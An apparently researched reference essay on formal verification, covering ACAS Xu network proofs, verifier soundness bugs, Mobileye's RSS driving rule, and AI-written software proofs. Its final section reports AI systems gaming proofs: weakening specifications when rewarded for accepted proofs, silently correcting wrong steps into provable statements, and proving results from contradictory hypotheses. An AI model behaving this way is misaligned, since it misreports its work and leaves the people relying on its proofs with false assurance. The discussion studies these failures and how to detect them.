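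Later descriptions are easier to misread. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) says Reluplex verified "safety properties" of the prototype's controller. The phrase is correct, because in formal methods a safety property is any statement that some specified thing never happens, but an aircraft buyer could easily take it to mean that the controller is safe. Four years after Bak and Tran's paper, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. That is reasonable as a comment on the size of network the method can handle, but it doesn't show whether the right properties were verified.

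### Proofs with exact numbers, computers that round

The Reluplex proofs also have a weakness in their trusted base, the unproved parts that must be right for a proof to hold. The proofs assume that a network's calculations are exact, but computers round the results.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a network running on it gives the advice with the lowest score. The score for "clear of conflict" is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, and the score for a left turn is 100 + 0.6. The exact scores are 100.8 and 100.6, so a proof can correctly show that the network advises the turn. But the computer rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again, while the turn's score rounds to 101. The network therefore advises "clear of conflict", which the proof ruled out. The result also depends on the order of the additions, because adding 0.4 and 0.4 first makes both scores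 101.

Real computers keep many more digits, but a large network performs millions of additions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. They tested image classifiers with a verifier, a program that checks whether a network has a stated property. For certain images, the verifier had reported that no small change could alter the label, but Jia and Rinard found small changes that did. The rounding errors also differed between ordinary processors and graphics chips, and between methods of calculation on the same chip, so a network that behaves as proved in one setup may not in another.

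The verifier, Reluplex, also rounds numbers, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower, so they used floating-point arithmetic, measured the accumulated error at intervals, and restarted from more accurate numbers when the error grew too large. They wrote that this increased their confidence but did not guarantee a correct result.

As with the water tank, the remedy is to build the error into the model. If every computed score is within e of the exact one, it is enough to prove that "clear of conflict" scores more than 2e above the highest-scoring turn. Rounding can lower the first score by at most e and raise the second by at most e, so their order can't change. Someone still has to establish e for the software and chip used in flight. Some verifiers already include such error limits, and Jia and Rinard argue that all of them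 should.

Rounding matters most when an attacker chooses the input, because without an attacker it changes the advice only if two scores happen to be almost equal. The encounter with an intruder from behind can occur without nearly equal scores, so the specification gap looks like the larger problem for a collision-avoidance system.

### Verifiers that call an unsafe network safe

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, as can the proof checkers and verified software discussed elsewhere in this reference. A bug that makes a verifier wrongly report that a network is safe is hard to notice. When a verifier reports that a network is unsafe, it can supply an input that breaks the property, which anybody can check by running the network, but a report that the network is safe usually comes with nothing comparable to check.

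At an international competition in 2023, the verifier Marabou classified every case in one set of image-recognition problems as safe. No other entrant could find a counterexample. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems with an outside program that Marabou relied on.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a test for this kind of mistake. The researchers trained 26 small networks to behave well almost everywhere but fail on inputs they had chosen. They kept only the 206 failures that strong automated attacks could not find. Any verifier that called one of these cases safe was wrong.

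Three of the four verifiers tested made that mistake, on five of the networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both used a software package that relied on a false assumption about one type of network layer, so comparing their answers would not have exposed it. The package's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The third was the 2023 version of Marabou. The cause of its errors remained unknown, but the 2024 version made no false claims on the networks it could handle. None of the verifiers made a false claim about the plainer networks in the test, which use the same kind of nodes as the ACAS Xu networks.

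The competition has since adopted hidden counterexamples. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that part of the 2025 competition had one, so a verdict of "safe" probably meant a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this year's contest a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. On the 60 cases designed to test soundness, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT had eight.

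Ladner and colleagues count both false "safe" verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples as incorrect results, so their totals don't show how often a verifier called an unsafe network safe. One entrant, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, but its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

Other false verdicts may have gone undetected. On the same set of image problems that exposed Marabou's errors in 2023, a verifier called ACT declared all 200 cases safe, while the competition's winner declared 123 safe. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks for that set. Its verdicts may all be correct, but the competition had no way to confirm them.

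Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's behaviour, searches around the most extreme results, and answers "safe" if the range it has found contains no violation. This isn't a proof, and SobolBox's developer describes the answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The results tables still list 204 of them in the same column as other entrants' proofs, so a reader who sees only the tables can't tell which answers are proofs. The detailed tables label that column "Verified".

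Rounding also remains a problem. In earlier years the judges allowed small numerical errors in counterexamples, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation. In the longer term they want verifiers to supply a proof with every "safe" verdict. A separate checker could then examine the proof, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

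### The size of networks in 2026

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is much faster than it was in 2017. In this year's competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each, and many took only a few seconds. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall with no incorrect results. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

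Verifiers can also handle much larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. That network is still far smaller than a frontier AI model.

A complicated structure, like large size, can make a network hard to verify. Most verifiers failed in many cases on some such networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Accuracy also suffers when networks are trained to make proofs easier. One image classifier trained this way for the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of test images that the label stays correct under very small changes to the image.

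The properties have grown less than the networks. For the network with 138 million parameters, the properties are that changing some pixels by a limited amount doesn't change the label. Like the ACAS Xu properties, they concern one answer at a time.

### Formal methods found the fault

Researchers in the field can reply that Bak and Tran's work is itself formal verification, and that it succeeded where testing did badly. Before the networks existed, engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of the same size with the networks, under the assumptions of their proof. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions when the aircraft were at the same height, but an average of only 0.07 when they were changing height relative to each other, so most batches of the second kind would have contained none. Even 150 million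 simulations of that kind produced no near collision in which the aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the formal method found one at 964 feet per second.

This is a strong reply, because the open-loop proofs missed the near collisions due to the properties researchers had chosen to prove, and a better specification revealed the faults. Bak and Tran also prove that, with a fine enough grid, their method will either prove the rounded system safe or find a real near collision in the original system.

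They also suggest a way to close the gap between the two systems. If engineers build the rounding into the aircraft's software, a proof about the rounded version applies directly to the system that flies. Rounding may make the advice slightly worse, but the system then behaves like a large lookup table, whatever kind of network it contains. Because the method only runs the networks, it also avoids assuming exact arithmetic, provided the aircraft's computer produces the same results as the one used for the proof.

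The competition now also includes closed-loop problems. In one set, verifiers must determine whether a controller keeps a system within safe limits from every permitted state, and three verifiers solved all 12 cases. Another set concerns the stability of a small four-rotor flying robot, and two verifiers solved all 80 cases. To make the second set manageable, its designers replaced the equations for the robot's flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to a robot that flies as the network predicts, and someone has to compare those predictions with the flight of a real robot.

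## A mathematical safety rule for self-driving cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules with a proof that covers whole encounters between vehicles, whereas the first proofs about ACAS Xu covered one piece of advice at a time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras then owned by Intel.

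"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to judging safety by miles driven. By its figures, a human driver has a fatal crash about once in a million hours, and it predicts that society will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

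RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another. The rule against hitting the car in front has the simplest formula.

### The following distance

Suppose a car travelling at speed v_r follows another travelling at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at its maximum rate, a, during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b.

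While reacting, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. A car braking at a steady rate b from speed v stops in v²/(2b), so the rear car needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b). The front car stops in v_f²/(2B). The minimum gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances, or zero if the result is negative:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

With both cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a reaction time of half a second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², this gives

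d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car then has ρ seconds before it must brake at b or harder, and it must keep doing so until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was just large enough when the danger began, so the rear car can't hit the one in front before the gap is safe again. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this case in KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program, and proves that the cars never collide in the model.

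If worn tyres or a wet patch cut the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 125 metres. The 83-metre gap that met the rule is then 41 metres short, and the rear car hits the stationary front car at 57 km/h. The formula is still correct, but the braking rate used for the rear car was wrong.

### Slopes, ice and adjustable numbers

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined where such numbers come from. Intel paid for the research and employed Weast, so the difficulties it lists are more persuasive for coming from a friendly review.

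Worn tyres are only one way to lose braking power. Brakes weaken when they overheat or when a puddle wets them. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping it. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost 1 m/s² of braking. If grip limits the braking of both cars in the example above, this slope lowers b to about 3 and B to about 7, and the minimum gap rises from 83 to about 116 metres, even though neither car has a fault.

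The two cars may be on different road surfaces. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. They also list events that no sensible choice of numbers would cover, such as a boulder that falls in front of the front car and stops it faster than any brakes could.

They found a gap in the formula as well. It compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if b is smaller than B, as the 2017 proof assumes. A rear car with better brakes can catch the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point lies further back. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s with b = 8 comes up behind a heavy lorry doing 20 m/s with B = 2, with ρ and a as before. The rear car would stop in 77 metres and the lorry in 100, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the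 car is much faster, and it needs a gap of almost 19 metres to avoid running into the lorry on the way. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula, which adds up the distance the rear car gains until the two speeds are equal:

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + (a + B)·ρ²/2 + (v_r − v_f + (a + B)·ρ)²/(2(b − B))

This problem arises when a car estimates the braking of the vehicle ahead so that it can follow more closely. A designer who always assumes a high B avoids the problem.

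The usual reply is that the numbers can be adjusted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the numbers could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and a Mobileye fact sheet adds that they can vary by country. The 2017 paper also acknowledges a drawback of caution. If B is infinite, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the gap would grow to 139 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to choose reasonable values.

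The reply is correct, but a car can use the number for ice only if it detects the ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated how much difference this makes. The table gives some of their minimum gaps, in metres, between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Braking is measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²).

| Front car's braking | Rear car brakes at 0.1–0.3 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
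|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 306 | 38 | 9 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 338 | 70 | 41 |
| Over 1 g | 370 | 102 | 72 |

The gaps in their full table range from 1.4 to 727 metres. No single value would suit every road, because a gap long enough to be safe on ice would be intolerably long on a dry summer day.

They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice", and proving the rule separately for the worst case in each. The car then has to determine which region it is in. It could use weather reports and maps, and brake gently occasionally to check its grip. It could also switch to a cautious region before it had direct evidence, for example when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather.

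Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. They answer that it separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate, and that engineers can test the worst case of each region on a track. That improves on a single global guess. But if the car selects the 41-metre region when its tyres are on ice that belongs in the 338-metre region, it will be almost 300 metres too close. In the risk formula from the first section, q is now largely the chance that the car has picked the wrong region, and the proofs don't reduce that chance.

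### Not to blame, but in a crash

The full RSS theorem is about blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a road user as responsible for a crash if they broke the rules for responding to danger, and prove that a car that always obeys those rules is never responsible. Passengers mostly want to avoid crashes rather than blame, so there is a specification gap. The 2017 paper contains examples of it.

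In one example, a pedestrian at a crossing has a red light and the car has a green one, so the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them, "the vehicle is not responsible". In another, a car follows a second car on a motorway. The second car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary third car, and the first car hits the stationary one. The paper concludes that it isn't clear whether anybody involved is to blame.

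The rule for following distance has the same kind of gap. Suppose the front car in the first example brakes at 1 g instead of the assumed 8 m/s² because a child has run into the road. The rear car responds perfectly and still hits it at about 33 km/h. Under RSS, the front driver is responsible because they braked harder than B. In the example with worn tyres, the rear car is to blame because it failed to brake at b, so even the guarantee about blame fails.

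Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a good reason for defining safety in terms of blame. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from steering into it. It could rule that out only by staying off the road. The fifth rule also requires the car to swerve or brake to avoid a crash that someone else would cause, if it can do so within set limits. And they prove that if *all* road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on driver assistance, offers mathematical guarantees of safety on the same condition, "when all agents comply with RSS".

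So about the most anyone could prove for one car among human drivers is that it won't be to blame for a crash. How much safety that provides depends on how often other people break the proof's assumptions, which can only be measured from traffic data.

### What the car sees

The theorem also assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. If the sensors miss a lorry, the planner treats the lane as empty and can drive the car into the lorry while obeying every rule. The 2017 paper calls the driving policy "provably safe" in the sense that its decisions won't cause crashes, but states that sensing mistakes, software bugs or broken hardware can still lead to crashes that are the car's fault.

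For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues return to statistics, with a clever way to reduce the amount of data. Three separate systems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. If each makes a given kind of serious mistake with probability p per hour, the combined system makes a serious mistake with a probability of at most

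6 · c · p²

Here c measures how much two systems tend to fail together, and c = 1 if they fail independently. If c = 1, each system can fail about once in 77,000 hours and the two together will still make only one serious mistake in a billion hours. Engineers can check that each system meets this rate with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion.

The result now depends on c. If 1% of the camera's misses happen at the same moment as a radar miss, perhaps because something unusual on the road makes both fail, the two fail together about once in 8 million hours. That is 130 times the target rate, and testing each system separately wouldn't reveal it. The paper gives sensible physical reasons to expect different sensors to fail from different causes. These reasons support a low value of c, but they aren't a measurement of it.

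### From "won't be blamed" to "safe"

Intel publicized the proof on 17 October 2017 in a press release headlined with a "Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". Intel made a narrower promise in the first paragraph, of a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". The release also quoted Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that self-driving cars can't avoid every accident.

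Elsewhere the release went further, describing a state in which the car can't be the cause of an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". This is nearly true by definition, since under the paper's definitions a driver who brakes harder than B takes the blame. A reader without those definitions would reasonably think that the car could cope with anything other drivers did, whereas the paper says that the proof fails and "there might be an accident". The release said that self-driving cars have 360-degree vision but did not mention that the proof assumes they see correctly.

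Thirteen days later, FutureFive New Zealand ran the headline *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe* (2017). The article repeated Intel's sentence about blame, but anyone who read only the headline was told that the cars had been proved safe.

The research literature has also overstated the theorem. A survey of driving risks, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), credits the 2017 paper with demonstrating that, under its assumptions, a car's planning "will never lead to a dangerous situation". In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is too small, and other drivers routinely cause this by cutting in. Most of the rules cover how the car should respond once that has happened.

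Mobileye did discuss perception publicly. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, Shashua wrote in Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* that even detecting and classifying objects is challenging. Two months later, Intel and Mobileye began testing cars in Jerusalem. Intel's *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem, You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (2018) says one aim was "to prove that" RSS "increases safety", using "prove" in the everyday sense. This was the right thing to test, because the theorem can't show how much safer the rules make a car in real traffic.

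### Standards and regulators

Mobileye hoped that the whole industry would adopt the rules. Intel (2019) reported that the Chinese company Baidu had released the first open-source version, and said this demonstrated that RSS was "truly a technology-neutral solution for safety". Baidu's release showed that another company could program the rules. A Chinese industry alliance later approved a standard based on RSS, including the minimum distance and the proper response, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

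American regulators were more reserved. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked for comments on how to judge self-driving systems. The agency listed RSS among several approaches it was monitoring, along with a rival model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and mentioned other standards for how companies develop and check their systems (Open Road Law Blog, *NHTSA Releases Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Automated Driving System Safety*, 2020). Intel (2021) recommended formal models as part of a wider framework, to define openly what counts as safe driving, but did not ask the agency to accept the proof as sufficient.

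The international standard that followed is more modest than the 2017 press release. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it as IEEE 2846 in April 2022. Jack Weast had chaired the working group for more than two years. When he stepped down, Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a competitor of Mobileye, became acting chair, IEEE (2022) reported. For a number of traffic scenarios, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users, of the kind that B expresses, that developers have to consider in their safety models. It does not prescribe the RSS formula.

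The IEEE working group states clearly on its web page, *WG*, that errors of perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". The group repeated the warning for its 2024 guide to choosing and checking the assumptions, and for a 2025 amendment. The standard also supports the defenders of formal methods, because competitors worked together to agree on written assumptions.

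Researchers have also used the rule in a way that does not depend on the whole theorem. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) considers a car that leaves some of its driving calculations to a remote computer. When the RSS distance is violated, the car switches back to its own computer. An unprepared switch took 96 milliseconds on average, and the researchers shortened it by having the car's own software ready in advance. In the motorway example, adding 96 milliseconds to ρ would lengthen the minimum gap by about 5 metres. Used this way, the formula is a run-time monitor, which is useful as long as its measurements are right.

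### Mobileye's case for safety today

Mobileye now judges perception and driving decisions separately. It measures perception by the average time between failures, using redundant sensors and recorded data from billions of miles. For driving decisions, it relies on a proof instead of statistics. Its goal there is "zero events", and it says RSS achieves this by guaranteeing that the car will never cause an accident.

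Adding the count of missed objects to the count of planner errors would leave out the crash with the worn tyres. The sensors detected the car in front and measured its distance and speed correctly, and the planner followed the formula, so neither count would include the crash.

Mobileye has a safeguard against this because it no longer relies on the separate figures alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the time between failures of the whole system to be at least as long as for human drivers. An overall count includes the crash with the worn tyres, whoever was at fault. The paper also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risks and the company to be open about where it draws the line. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), Shashua gave a baby lying on the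 road as an example of an unreasonable risk and two simultaneous flat tyres as a reasonable one. Mobileye therefore now uses the rule alongside other evidence, although the rule's developers once called attempts to guarantee safety from mileage "naive at best".

Their old objection holds for a target of one fatal crash in a billion hours, but comparing a fleet with human drivers takes far less driving. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye plans to start its own American robotaxi service in 2027 with about 100 cars and to reach roughly 17,000 within five years. Human drivers average one fatal crash per million hours. If 17,000 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would cover a million hours about every six days. Minor crashes are much more common, so they give useful figures sooner. A study by the Insurance Institute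 for Highway Safety has already found that Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that crash figures are also incomplete, because they leave out robotaxis that block ambulances or drive past school buses. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, and later that month it said it was speeding up the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The RSS distance rule wouldn't address this problem either. A robotaxi that brakes gently to a stop in front of a fire station has kept a safe distance from everyone, and under the rule it would not be to blame if the fire engine hit it from behind.

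## Proofs about software written by AI

Software is easier to describe in a proof than traffic because people designed most of what the proof is about. Engineers can look up what each processor instruction does in a manual, but they can't look up how hard the next driver will brake. The main obstacle to proofs about software was labour. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. In 2026 AI models began to do this work at a far lower cost. The specification and the model of the system are now the parts most likely to be wrong, and an AI often writes those too.

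### Tests turned into proofs for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's project with Theorem, a verification firm. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share, for example to open images. Claude wrote the specifications, the proofs and, where it found bugs, the fixes.

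The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of generated inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to one part of a library. Claude turned these tests into specifications of roughly this form:

for every input d of at most n bytes, the test program runs on d without a memory error

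A memory error here means reading or writing outside the memory the program is supposed to use, which attackers can often exploit. If n were 1,000, there would be about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs. The proof covers all of them, whereas a fuzzer trying a million a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁵.

Starting from existing tests was sensible because developers had already decided which functions mattered and how to call them, so Claude didn't have to guess. But it also means that functions no test calls get no proof.

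РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, says the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked every proof. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the library and prove the repaired version.

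Sources disagree on the total length of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and РБК-Украина both give 180 million lines, and the latter puts a typical proof at about 600,000. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. The lower figure fits the other numbers, because 239 proofs of 600,000 lines would total 143 million, and a few unusually long proofs could account for the rest. A billion lines would require an average of more than four million per proof. People won't read the proofs at either length, and they don't need to if Rocq is sound.

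The project found hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of fuzzing. In one library, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that favours small, fast inputs would be unlikely to find it. The project also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These finds are valuable whatever one thinks of the proofs, because fixing the source code helps everyone who installs the software.

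The proofs apply much more narrowly. They cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of the Linux operating system. The programs are statically linked, so each file contains all the library code it needs. Most servers use other processors, and a compiler can translate the same line of code safely for one processor and unsafely for another.

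Suppose a bank uses one of the image libraries in a multithreaded server program on x86 chips, which most servers use. The repairs help the bank, but none of the proofs covers its program. If a manager hears that the library is "formally verified" and therefore removes the sandbox that isolates it from customer data, the bank loses a working protection.

According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof.

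Other engineers are already working to remove the restriction to RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, from start to finish. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Like Anthropic's project, this one works on compiled code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. As Keles points out, the models of the processor and of Linux remain in the trusted base and need checking by other means.

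Even if the proofs covered every processor, the property would leave a lot out. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would meet the specification because it would never make a memory error, but it would be useless.

### Cheap proofs and the specification

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code with "all its artisanal bugs". He wrote that it doesn't matter if the AI makes up nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

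This is right about proofs, but a checker has no way to reject a nonsensical specification. Take a program f that is supposed to sort lists, and a specification that seems to capture this:

for every list x, f(x) is in ascending order

The specification for a sorting program f might require only that, for any list x, the output f(x) is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification also has to require that f(x) contains the same items as x, each the same number of times. Most programmers would notice the omission in a one-line specification, but it is much harder to notice in one that runs to hundreds of lines in an unfamiliar notation.

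Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that an AI agent may have a reason to leave such a requirement out. If developers reward it for getting proofs accepted, weakening the statement can be easier than finding the bug. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in telling customers that AI needs expert help, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. They are also enthusiastic about using AI with formal methods to find bugs. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

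Rae and Alexander noted that trying to construct a proof can expose an ambiguous requirement. Someone who spends years on a proof has plenty of time to notice the ambiguity. When an AI does the work overnight, the people who will rely on the proof may never have had to think about what it proves.

People write wrong specifications as well. The libcrux specification described in the first section had contained the wrong rounding constant since its first version in August 2024. Symbolic Software (2026) found that the build had accepted the relevant module's proof without checking it, and so did not detect the mismatch between code and specification. An AI that wrote the missing proof would have found the mismatch, but it could then have either corrected the specification or wrongly changed the code to match it.

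An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much depends on knowing the right property. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, in which the software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. In some trials Claude had to work out the rule from the code, while in others the researchers supplied it.

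| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 2 confirmed |

The experiment doesn't directly test machine-checked verification, because its informal proofs are prose arguments with no checker. Stating a rule also gives the AI a hint about where to look for bugs. Still, an AI that found all 21 bugs when told what the program should do missed 13 of them when it had to work that out for itself.

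Recent Claude models have also memorized many of the older bugs, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new code. But the reviewing agent found new bugs too, including one in the security component Caliptra that could let a chip run unverified firmware. A proof that the code makes no memory errors would not have ruled out that bug.

### An impossible hypothesis

One way for a specification to go wrong is especially hard to spot, because it makes false claims provable. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a compact example in mathematics. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers deliberately changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Its translation amounts to this:

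for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

Lean correctly accepts a proof of this statement. For natural numbers, 3ˣ is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Kimina had made x a natural number, so its translation of the wrong step was true only because no x satisfies the premise. When it translated the correct version with 45, it correctly let x be any real number.

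A program can also satisfy a specification that rules nothing out. Suppose a specification requires that a program never leak a password "for every request that meets condition C". If no request can meet C, every program satisfies the specification, including one that prints the password on the screen.

To measure how often such translations occur, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 chains of mathematical reasoning that human experts had judged correct and split them into 12,784 steps. An AI then altered each step slightly to make it wrong. Three AI judges found that 97.8% of the alterations worked, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and another AI tried to prove or refute every translation. If the translation of an altered step can be proved, the system that translated it has turned a wrong claim into a true one,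 which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

All four systems built specially for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, generally made the most. The researchers suspect the cause is the training, which rewards statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made far fewer silent corrections. Both had more capable successors by the end of 2026, so the problem may well have shrunk further.

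The test also shows how a single score can hide the most dangerous kind of mistake. Let E be the share of correct steps that a system turns into false statements, S the share of altered steps that it turns into true ones, and F the share of all steps for which it produces nothing usable. If the alterations really are wrong, the share of unfaithful translations is at least

½·E + ½·S + F

Goedel had the best total of the four specialised systems because its E and F were low, but its S was usually the highest, and S matters most to someone using translations to catch errors. A low total also doesn't show that a system is faithful. Cornish and colleagues note that a system would get a perfect score if it translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong step as 0 = 1.

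In another project, an honest attempt at translation erased errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students check proofs by translating their steps into Lean. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high for the incorrect steps. In a dozen cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a product even as part of a statement, so the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the slip the system was supposed to reveal.

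Impossible hypotheses can also appear without anyone altering the input. An earlier version of a test for AI provers, described in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), included an olympiad problem about a repeating word. The translation was supposed to define N as the shortest length after which the word repeats. It required that no smaller number be such a length, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero letters always leaves it unchanged, so the hypothesis was impossible. An AI derived a contradiction from it and "proved" the result without doing any of the combinatorics.

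Software can detect many of these cases. The check in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. Kimina's statement should fail this check, because a proof from the impossible hypothesis works equally well for 51, 45 or the placeholder. The project's developers added the check because of a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The theorem's translation back into ordinary language had been judged faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other.

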